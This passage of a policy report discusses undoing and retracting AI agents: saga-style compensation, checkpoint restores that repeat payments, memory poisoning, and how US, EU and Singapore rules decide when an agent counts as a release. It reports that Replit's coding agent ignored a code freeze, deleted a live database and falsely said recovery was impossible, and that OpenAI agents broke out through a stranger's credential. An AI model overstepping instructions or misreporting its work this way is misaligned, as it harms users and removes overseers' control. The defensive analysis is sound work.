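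*Deployment Corrections* (2023) had already advised developers to prepare for such withdrawals. It recommends that they be able to restrict a model quickly after launch by blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts, removing a capability, forbidding some uses or shutting the model down. It includes the smaller steps because a shutdown breaks every application that depends on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many applications depended on either. The paper raises the concern that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw a model once customers had built on it.

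The framework is designed for models behind an API, but one of its hypothetical cases involves agents. A company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes agents built on its model practical for the first time. Some of those agents then run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services.

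This would work, but it would also stop thousands of agents that were functioning properly, perhaps after they had cancelled one flight but before they had booked another. The framework's limits on autonomy and tool use suit agents better. If a developer disables paying and sending but leaves reading and reporting on, each agent can still tell its user what it has left unfinished.

### A new model in the middle of a task

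A developer that withdraws a model has to decide what happens to agents in the middle of a task. If they finish on the withdrawn model, the developer keeps running something it has just judged unfit. If it cancels the tasks, it leaves customers with half-made arrangements. The most tempting option is to have the restored model take over each task.

The restored model then works from the withdrawn model's record, which contains the plan, notes on what is finished, and an interpretation of what the user allowed. If the record includes a note that the client has agreed to meet in Porto, the restored model can't verify the agreement from the record alone.

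We found no experiment that tests such a handover directly. The nearest evidence is from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run, so much of the record may depend on the error by the time anyone notices a problem. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have repeated after a restore.

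A different model might choose a better plan from the same starting point, so these figures may understate the benefit of replacing the model. But the new model would have to start from before the bad plan, and handovers don't normally start there. The figures are also rough, because an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.

A sensible handover would therefore make the restored model check the actual bookings, calendar and sent mail before relying on the notes. Wang and colleagues list this kind of re-checking among the controls that would have addressed most of the failures. Any approval the agent has not yet used should also lapse, because the user approved the step as the old model described it.

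### Stopping everything the agent started

A stop button may end the main agent without ending its subagents, which can be running on other machines with their own credentials. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes one remedy, in which the parent agent sends out a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the signal stops, each subagent's authority expires within a provable time limit, so nobody needs a complete list of subagents to stop them. The disadvantage is presumably that a broken network connection also halts agents that were doing nothing wrong.

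A time limit also allows a fast agent to do more than a slow one. If a permission lasts five minutes, a subagent that makes one request a second can send 300 more after its parent stops. Ding and colleagues cite a formal result that limits the number of operations instead, so a subagent with permission for 20 requests can send only 20, however fast it works. They also note that researchers have barely studied what should happen when someone withdraws only part of a permission that an agent has already passed on.

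Stopping an agent or restoring an earlier version doesn't cancel things the agent set up that continue without it. It may have written a script that runs every morning, set up a rule that forwards the user's email, or agreed to a hotel charge due on 1 March. To find these, the user needs a log of what the agent set up, which the harness must have kept from the beginning. If the agent copied a password into a script, the user also has to change the password.

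Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If an agent changes a booking by cancelling the old one and then making a new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves the traveller with no booking. So a developer needs one stop that takes effect at once, for an agent that is causing harm, and another that lets the agent reach a safe point first.

### Deleting one memory

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to copy every itinerary to a stranger's address, and the travel agent saves it to memory. The user finds and deletes the entry, but the instruction may remain in a summary, a search index, a log, a memory shared with other agents, or a procedure the agent wrote for itself. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that deletion has to extend to everything the agent derived from the entry. This requires a record of what was derived from what, which an agent usually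 destroys when it condenses fifty conversations into a paragraph.

The user may not know that there are memories to delete. An audit of 2,050 real memory entries, cited in the survey, found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

Restoring the whole memory from a copy made before the attack is simpler, but it also discards everything true the agent has learned since. Worse, it can bring back old permissions. If the user told the agent on Wednesday not to make overnight rebookings, and the agent keeps that rule in its memory, a copy from Monday still allows them. The restored agent may also buy a second ticket because it has no record of the one it bought on Tuesday. Permissions and the log of completed actions should therefore be stored where a memory restore can't change them.

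### Which actions can anyone undo?

A developer can replace an agent's memory with older data. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates this internal state, the agent's context and beliefs, from the state of the world it has acted on. A developer can always roll back the internal state by cutting the record off at an earlier step. How far anyone can roll back the world depends on the agent's actions, which the paper divides into four classes.

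| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Some other action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

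The first name is a little misleading, since "idempotent" normally describes an action that has the same effect whether someone does it once or twice.

Suppose a user changes their mind halfway through a task, and something the agent has already done conflicts with the new instructions. If the action only read something, there is nothing to undo, and if it was reversible, undoing it is usually easy. If it was compensable, somebody has to pay for the compensation. If it was irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the new instructions. A more capable model doesn't help, because the action has already happened. Developers can only give the agent better tools, such as a booking service that allows free cancellation, or have it leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

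Zhai and colleagues go too far when they turn this into a formula. They define ρ as the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)n hard-to-undo actions on average. This would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but it may not, so it is better to count the actions than the tools. For example, an agent with ρ = 0.5 may read eleven pages and send one email, which makes one hard-to-undo action in twelve steps instead of six.

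Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter test for exact restoration. The complete earlier state must have been recorded, the actor must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. On their scale, R0 actions have no effect; R1 actions pass this test; R2 actions can be compensated for at a bounded cost; R3 actions need a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair; and R4 actions are irreversible.

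Few actions pass. The paper classifies 536 tools that agents can connect to, of which 203 change something. Only 31 of these (15%) are R1, while 115 (57%) are R4. These draft labels are uncertain. When one author reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, so the draft may well be too optimistic.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, because deleting it later doesn't make the reader forget it. The classification should probably depend on what the message contains, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a passport number.

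### Sagas and the Lisbon trip

Database engineers faced a similar problem decades before language models. A bank's database can treat a transfer as a single transaction, so that if the second half fails, the first half is undone. This works badly for something that takes days, and an airline and a hotel will not hold their records open for each other. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for agents.

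A saga divides a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step Ti has a compensating action Ci that offsets it. If step k + 1 fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The full sequence is then T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1.

Suppose the travel agent has completed four steps for the Lisbon trip. It has moved a meeting in the traveller's private calendar, paid a hotel €600, emailed a client to suggest meeting in Lisbon on 10 March, and sent the hotel the traveller's passport number. Its fifth step is to book the flight, but the last seat has gone. The two sets of definitions classify the completed steps as follows.

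| Step | Compensating action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: move a calendar entry | C1: put the old entry back | Reversible | R1 | Nothing, if the agent saved the old entry and nobody has changed it since |
| T2: pay the hotel €600 | C2: cancel the room | Compensable | R2 | A €60 cancellation fee |
| T3: email the client | C3: send a correction | Compensable | R4 | A client who has read both emails and may have booked a flight |
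| T4: send the passport number | C4: ask the hotel to delete it | Irreversible | R4 | A hotel that has seen the number, and any copies it made |

The agent runs C4 first. If it cancelled the room before asking for the deletion, the hotel might no longer have a booking to match the request to. After C1, the log contains four completed compensating actions, but the traveller has lost €60, the client is confused, and the passport number has still been disclosed.

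A better order would reduce the damage. If the agent tries to book the flight first, it will find out that there is no seat before it makes the other booking. If it sends the client's email only after both bookings have succeeded, there is nothing to correct. But an agent can't postpone every irreversible step, since an airline may require the passport number before it issues a ticket.

Agents also make sagas harder to write. The programmer of an ordinary program sets its possible steps and can write the compensating actions in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. RAC, software by Perera and colleagues, therefore records every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate the completed steps in reverse order. It gets each pair of actions, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the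 tool's description or the developer, and asks a language model if neither supplies one.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is a dangerous one. In the Lisbon example, sending a passport number is the kind of step that has no listed inverse, so RAC could skip it and treat the rollback as complete. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats unknown actions as irreversible. This will produce some needless warnings, but it seems the better default.

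### Paying Bob twice

A rollback can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a faulty reply from the service crashes the agent. The harness automatically restores the agent from a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends Bob another $500.

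Each bank transfer has a unique reference, and the bank guards against repeated requests by ignoring a second one with the same reference. Ordinary software sends exactly the same request when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may generate a new reference, in which case the bank treats the two requests as separate transfers. Small rounding differences in the processor can change a model's output even at the setting that should make it repeatable. If the developer has replaced the model between the two requests, the second is presumably even less likely to match the first.

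In the experiment, which used a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials of one setup can't show how common this is in practice, but Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale effects from tool calls in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a one-time permission. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the agent uses it, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

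The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a log outside the agent of the agent's irreversible actions. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent was repeating a payment, ACRFence would return the bank's original reply without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. It would also warn the agent when a token had already been used. Nobody had built ACRFence when the paper appeared, and the small model could make mistakes.

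The harness could assign each payment's reference before the model makes the request and store it outside the checkpoint, so that the bank would recognise a repeated payment. This would have saved the $500, but it wouldn't stop a restored agent from choosing a different recipient.

### How far the systems of 2026 get

Several research systems from 2026 restore more than an agent's conversation. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists CRAB, which decides what to save based on an action's effects on the operating system; DeltaBox, which quickly restores files and running programs; and AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context together with its environment. CRAB can also give a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat finished work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives a machine-checkable definition of correct resumption, tests five agent frameworks against it, and supplies a repair. These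 tools are useful for coding agents, which work mostly on one machine, but they can't reverse effects elsewhere, such as a payment to a hotel.

Other experiments deal with effects that are harder to reverse.

| Source | Result | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | When users changed their instructions halfway, going back only to the first conflict gave results as good as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps | Simulated tools with known classes; irreversible steps stay done |
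| Perera and colleagues | RAC recovered 1.5 to 8 times more efficiently, in time and text processed, than methods that leave recovery to a language model | Treats steps with no known compensation as harmless |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Merging versions of a file removed an agent's edit and kept a colleague's later work in another paragraph, in 4 of 4 files | Edits to the same line need a person |

In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the entire file erased the colleague's later work every time. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added afterwards, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Both rollbacks would have passed a test that only compares the result with the original state. The files and databases were small and artificial, but the mistake is easy to make with real ones.

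Rollback remains a small part of research on agents. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works about lasting memory and other stored state, and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. No works from before 2025 offered rollback, and 9.5% of those from 2026 did. The 27 include systems that only restore the agent's own records or compensate for an unfinished workflow, so even fewer can reverse effects outside the agent. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state was corrupted, or what resources it required. It covers research papers and doesn't claim to be exhaustive, so companies may have better tools that they haven't described.

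### Replit deletes a database

The best-known practical case involved a much simpler kind of rollback. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

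When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false. He tried the rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said at the time that a rollback included database changes. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on how to repair it, so users should be able to find the instructions and the undo button without asking the agent.

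Restoring the data also did not change the agent's behaviour. Lemkin went back to work, and on 20 July the agent broke another code freeze. The documentation that The Stack quotes said a rollback also discarded the conversation with the AI. If so, the restored agent would have had no record of the deletion or of Lemkin's complaints unless he explained everything again.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. SFist (2025) reports that he also announced better rollback and a separation between development databases, where the agent tries things out, and production databases, which hold the real data. The separation is probably more valuable, because it keeps an agent's experiments away from customers' records.

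Recovery on Replit now has several parts. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the application but leaves the databases alone by default, though the user can choose to include the development database. The production database needs a separate procedure. Replit's *Data recovery* says that users on the Core plan have 7 days of history and those on the Pro and Teams plans have 28, so a Core user who notices missing records eight days after losing them is too late to restore them this way. Separate procedures are inconvenient in an emergency, but they let a user undo an hour of bad code without also losing an hour of customers' orders.

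### Would prevention be better?

Lemkin would not have needed a rollback if the agent had obeyed him. One could argue that developers should put their effort into confirmations and limits rather than rollback. The worst actions cannot be undone, undoing others can repeat payments or erase other people's work, and undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

An agent has to ask before it takes an action that can't be undone. Nobody can take back a passport number once the agent has sent it. When OpenAI's unreleased model opened a public pull request, closing the request did not stop other contestants from using the idea in it.

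But preventive measures can fail too, as when the agent ignored Lemkin's code freeze. Stricter rules can also make agents less useful. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks any action for which it can't find an adequate way back. In tests with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Most of those gains were for weaker models. Stronger models often did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. These scores measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, so the gate may still have been worth having in some of the cases where scores didn't rise, but it clearly stopped a lot of legitimate work.

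Each confirmation request takes some of the user's attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. But it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 of the attacks they could trace to a particular step, while the simple rule would have stopped 18. The whole gain came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. So classifying actions by reversibility can improve the choice of which actions need approval, but it doesn't reduce the number of interruptions.

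Undo can reduce the number of approval requests, at least for actions that a user can really reverse. If the harness saves the old calendar entry and nobody else has seen the change, the agent can move a meeting without asking and tell the user afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi suggest this policy for R1 actions. For R2 actions, such as a hotel booking with a known cancellation fee, they would let the user approve a budget in advance. The user then has more attention left for actions that are harder to reverse, such as emailing a client or sharing a passport number.

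Developers should check that an action can be undone before they remove the confirmation step for it. They could delete the data in a copy of a customer's database, add new records, and time how long it takes to restore the old data without losing the new.

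## What laws and official guidance treat as a release

Several laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish a report or notify an authority, but only when a particular event occurs, usually the release of a model. A developer may therefore not have to tell anyone when it makes an agent more autonomous without releasing a model, for example by removing a confirmation step, giving the agent a bank card, or letting it work unsupervised for a month.

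### California, New York and Illinois

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so the American duties come from three states' laws. All three laws would let a developer meet some of these duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

| Law | Signed | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
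|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later | 72 hours |

New York's legislators passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed it and replaced it with a new text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment that the governor signed in March as the final version. The amended act is closer to California's law than the original. In Illinois, the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits do not start until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

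The laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text of SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is whoever trained such a model, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. To "deploy" is to "make a frontier model available to a third party", whether to use it, change it, copy it or combine it with other software.

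A developer must publish a report only when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, among other things. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in them. A system card can serve as the report.

A developer that puts an existing model into a new agent is clearly deploying the model, because customers get it combined with other software. But the weights are neither new nor modified. The laws define a model by its training, and adding a harness, a payment tool or a longer time limit involves no training. The most natural reading is that a new agent built on an old model needs no new report.

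However, a developer can change that result through its own rules. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to require a new report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. So a developer whose framework counts any new power to spend money as a substantial modification would probably have to report before adding payments, but one whose framework mentions only retraining would not.

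Developers therefore have a good deal of control over their own trigger. They can also change it, but they must publish and justify any "material modification" to the framework within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define that term either.

The definition of "deploy" also excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, which matters for staged releases. This sensibly lets a company send a model to safety testers before it has written the report. But a developer could describe a pilot with 1,000 customers as an evaluation, and the laws don't specify how many users or how much revenue would make that implausible. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's Senate passed has a slightly wider exception, which also covers research.

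### Models and systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately, which suits agents better. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. High-risk systems are, roughly, systems that make or support important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so the 2026 date may not hold.

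Three events matter under the Act. "Placing on the market" is the first time someone makes a particular model or system available in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, by a customer or by the supplier itself. A "substantial modification" is a later change to a system that its provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

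An agent product is a system, so its launch is a new placing on the market even if the model inside has been on sale for a year. For most agents the consequences are light. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. This requirement would cover a dot writing to a landlord. A high-risk agent needs a full assessment before launch and a new one after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning. A provider that described its agent's memory well enough in the first assessment could therefore let the memory grow without a new assessment.

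The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mostly use computing power as the test. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company could build a very powerful harness without using any computing power that counts toward that threshold.

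The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful here. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and update it when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The code's examples of what could undermine it include access to additional tools, more computing power at run time, and changes in how companies build the model into systems. No other binding or semi-binding text considered here lists a new tool as a possible reason to reassess a model.

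### A launch, then payments, then weeks alone

Suppose a large company trained a frontier model, put it on the market in late 2026 and made all the required filings. The company sells in all three states and the EU, and has signed the code of practice. In February 2027 it launches an always-on personal agent that uses the same weights. In May it adds payments. In August it removes the one-day limit on tasks, so agents can work unsupervised for weeks.

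| Text | February: launch of the agent | May: payments | August: weeks unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A new system reaches the market; people must know they are dealing with AI | A new assessment only if the agent is high-risk and nobody planned the change | The same test as in May |
| EU code of practice | An updated model report, if the new tools materially weaken the safety case | The same test; unclear whether payments meet it | The same test; unclear whether longer tasks meet it |
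| California's SB 53 | No report, unless the company's framework treats the agent as a substantial modification | As in February | As in February; an incident report within 15 days if something goes badly enough wrong |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, though the state does not require a framework until 2028 | As in February | As in February, with 72 hours for an incident |

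Only the February launch clearly triggers a legal duty, and only in the EU, where the duty is mostly to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The May and August changes don't clearly require a report or notice to anyone, though they probably add more risk than the launch did. The May change lets an agent spend its user's money, and the August change lets it do so with nobody around.

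New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. New York requires developers to keep the statement up to date. It lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer would have to amend it after moving office but not after enabling two million agents to make payments.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how companies build agents. If the company had trained the model further to make it better at long tasks, the agent would contain a modified model, and the state laws might require a report in February. Customers would notice little difference between that agent and one that got the same ability from a better harness. It is also unclear what happens if the company keeps the one-day limit but lets users switch it off, because the company offers the setting but each user decides when to use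 it.

If the agent's developer had rented another company's model through an API, New York's law would not apply to the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The maintainers of an open harness such as OpenClaw are not frontier developers either. The EU's rules on systems do apply to companies that sell agents built on another company's model.

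### When something goes wrong

Incident reporting is the only American duty that could apply no matter how long ago the developer released the model. But the three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It means a theft of weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis that amendments in that state limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

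The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deception could apply. That category excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape from OpenAI's own controls, so the exception might not have protected it. A regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived the company rather than just finding a vulnerability in its network. The case of an agent that emptied a few hundred customers' bank accounts would be easier to decide, because it would fall well short of every threshold.

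The definition of catastrophic risk is also hard to apply to agents. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion is reasonable when a company attaches a chatbot to a badly built dam and the dam fails. But in an agent, the harness and the model produce each action together. After a large loss, a developer could blame a flaw in the harness that let a stranger's instructions through, and an investigator would have to work out how much the model contributed by obeying them.

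### Does "deploy" include a company's own use?

Before California passed SB 53, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU to see whether existing language could cover a company's use of its own unreleased systems. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

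The finding concerns what the words could mean "under specific interpretations", not what a court or regulator would decide. It is also dated, because the three states have since tied "deploy" to third parties, which excludes a developer's own staff. In that respect, the newest American laws are narrower than many of the texts in the review.

The states regulate internal use through other provisions. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It also has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that other schedule itself, while in New York the state office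 has to agree to it. The laws exempt these summaries from public disclosure.

This improves on release norms that start at launch. But "extensively" is undefined, and an agent can reach the Internet without being used extensively. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's credential during training, before there was a finished model to use widely.

The EU Act has the opposite pattern. A company can trigger the Act's duties for a system by putting it into service for its own use. For general-purpose models, the Act's preamble exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception is close to the idea that duties should begin when an unreleased agent first connects to the outside world. But the detailed rules for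 such testing, on registration, consent and withdrawal, were written for planned trials of high-risk systems and probably don't cover an agent that escapes from a test on a server.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment, set tiers of internal access, and share key information with selected government agencies. They draw on rules for handling dangerous materials, such as those for makers of new pesticides and laboratories that keep biological agents, which restrict access and use long before anyone sells a product. The comparison is fair in part, but laboratories can usually count their samples, which is harder to do with an AI agent that can be copied in seconds.

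### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, released guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on the subject and concluded that Singapore's seemed to be the only formal framework of its kind. That may have been true in January, but by July several countries' cybersecurity agencies had jointly published advice on adopting agents, and a Chinese standards body was drafting a safety specification for them.

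IMDA describes agentic AI as "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives", and admits that there is no agreed, precise definition of an agent. A vague definition matters less in voluntary guidance, whose readers mostly know whether they are running an agent, than in a law with million-dollar fines, where it would be a serious defect.

The framework has no single moment of release. It recommends checkpoints for human approval at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and user-set limits. It also calls for organisations to keep checking after deployment that an agent still works as intended and has not drifted. In the hypothetical case, a large payment in May would need approval no matter how long the agent had been on sale, and the checks would continue through the unattended weeks from August.

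The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 people from 13 countries helped to write, comes closer to a test for launch. It lists autonomy, sensitivity of field and scope as release criteria under a principle it calls "validated deployment". Each of the three steps in the hypothetical changes at least one of these criteria and would therefore call for a new evaluation. The launch gives the model tools, payments take it into a more sensitive field, and weeks of unattended work increase its autonomy.

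The Consensus also divides the work. An agent's developer builds the test environments and grading methods. The organisation that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to allow and when to expand or restrict it. Outside evaluators check the agent in realistic, changing surroundings. This division makes sense because a hospital that connects its agent to patient records can't build a good test of prompt injection, and the developer can't know about that connection in advance.

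The principle gives little detail on retraction. The clearest example is a proposal from Amazon's cloud business to reduce an agent's autonomy automatically when the system detects a security event. This is more precise than most rollback policies because it specifies both when to act and what to reduce. However, the Consensus doesn't set a number for any of its three criteria or require anyone to report to a regulator. Two companies could both claim to follow the principle even if one tested a payment feature for a day and the other tested the same feature for three months.

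A companion principle, "runtime assurance", addresses the problem that an agent's memory can change its behaviour after approval. The Consensus recommends monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, and checking new information before it enters long-term memory. An agent can then lose its approval by changing, even if its developer has done nothing.

### Rules that attach to actions

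Some researchers would apply the rules to each action an agent takes. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that most violations by agents depend on a sequence of actions. For example, an agent may read a customer file but shouldn't then email it to an outsider.

Their policy engine, like the control software in *CAGE-1*, checks each step from outside the agent. Each policy calculates the probability that the next step would break a rule, based on which agent is acting, its path (everything it has done so far in the task), the action it proposes next, and the current state of the organisation. The engine can then allow the step, block it or send it to a person.

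For example, suppose the personal agent tries to pay €300 to an account it has never paid before. If its path contains only the user's request and a hotel's usual invoice, the policy might return a probability of 0.001, and the payment goes through. If the agent has just read a stranger's email that mentions the same account, the policy might return 0.4, and the engine asks the user, even though the permission and the amount are the same.

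Kaptein and colleagues use this scheme to show what existing controls miss. Ordinary access control is a policy that ignores the path, so it either allows both payments or blocks both. Prompt instructions make a bad path less likely but cannot stop one. A person can judge a case better than any formula, but only if something decides when to ask the person and what to show them. A reviewer who sees only the account number and the amount cannot know about the stranger's email.

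Because the engine works with probabilities, an organisation can also set a limit for all its agents together. If 10,000 agents each make 50 payments a day, and each payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule, the organisation should expect five violations a day. If it will accept only one, it has to block or review enough of the riskiest payments to prevent the other four.

The weak point is the source of the probabilities. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, there would be 50 violations a day, but the engine would still predict five. Kaptein and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as an open problem, and their paper offers a framework without experiments. Someone also has to think of each policy in advance, which is hard when an agent can write its own tools. An agent that writes a program to send email might bypass an engine that monitors only the official email tool.

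Still, a rule of this kind doesn't depend on a release. It applies for as long as the agent runs, no matter whether the developer, the user or the agent itself made the last change. But it gives outsiders no role. A company can run a perfect policy engine without a regulator or customer learning that its agents have started making payments.

### Should the trigger be a model or a permission?

The case for model-based triggers is mostly practical. Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use and so know whether the law will apply. The state laws also count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Because few companies can afford such training, a small office can supervise them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025),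 which informed SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training or deploying a model, and that outsiders can verify. But the review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has duties. The department is not instructed to review "deploy" or "substantially modified", which determine when those duties apply, although most of the difficulties agents create concern that timing.

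Triggers based on permissions would track risk more closely than triggers based on training computation. In the hypothetical case, the training computation is the same in February, May and August, but the damage the agent could do on its own keeps growing. An agent that works for weeks may also use a great deal of computing power at run time, none of which counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

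If a law required a notice for every permission change, and a million users each changed one permission a month, it would produce 12 million notices a year, too many for anyone to read. A law could instead require one notice when a developer first offers a kind of permission, such as spending money or running for more than a day without approval. If thirty widely used products each added four such permissions a year, a regulator would receive 120 notices and could read them all.

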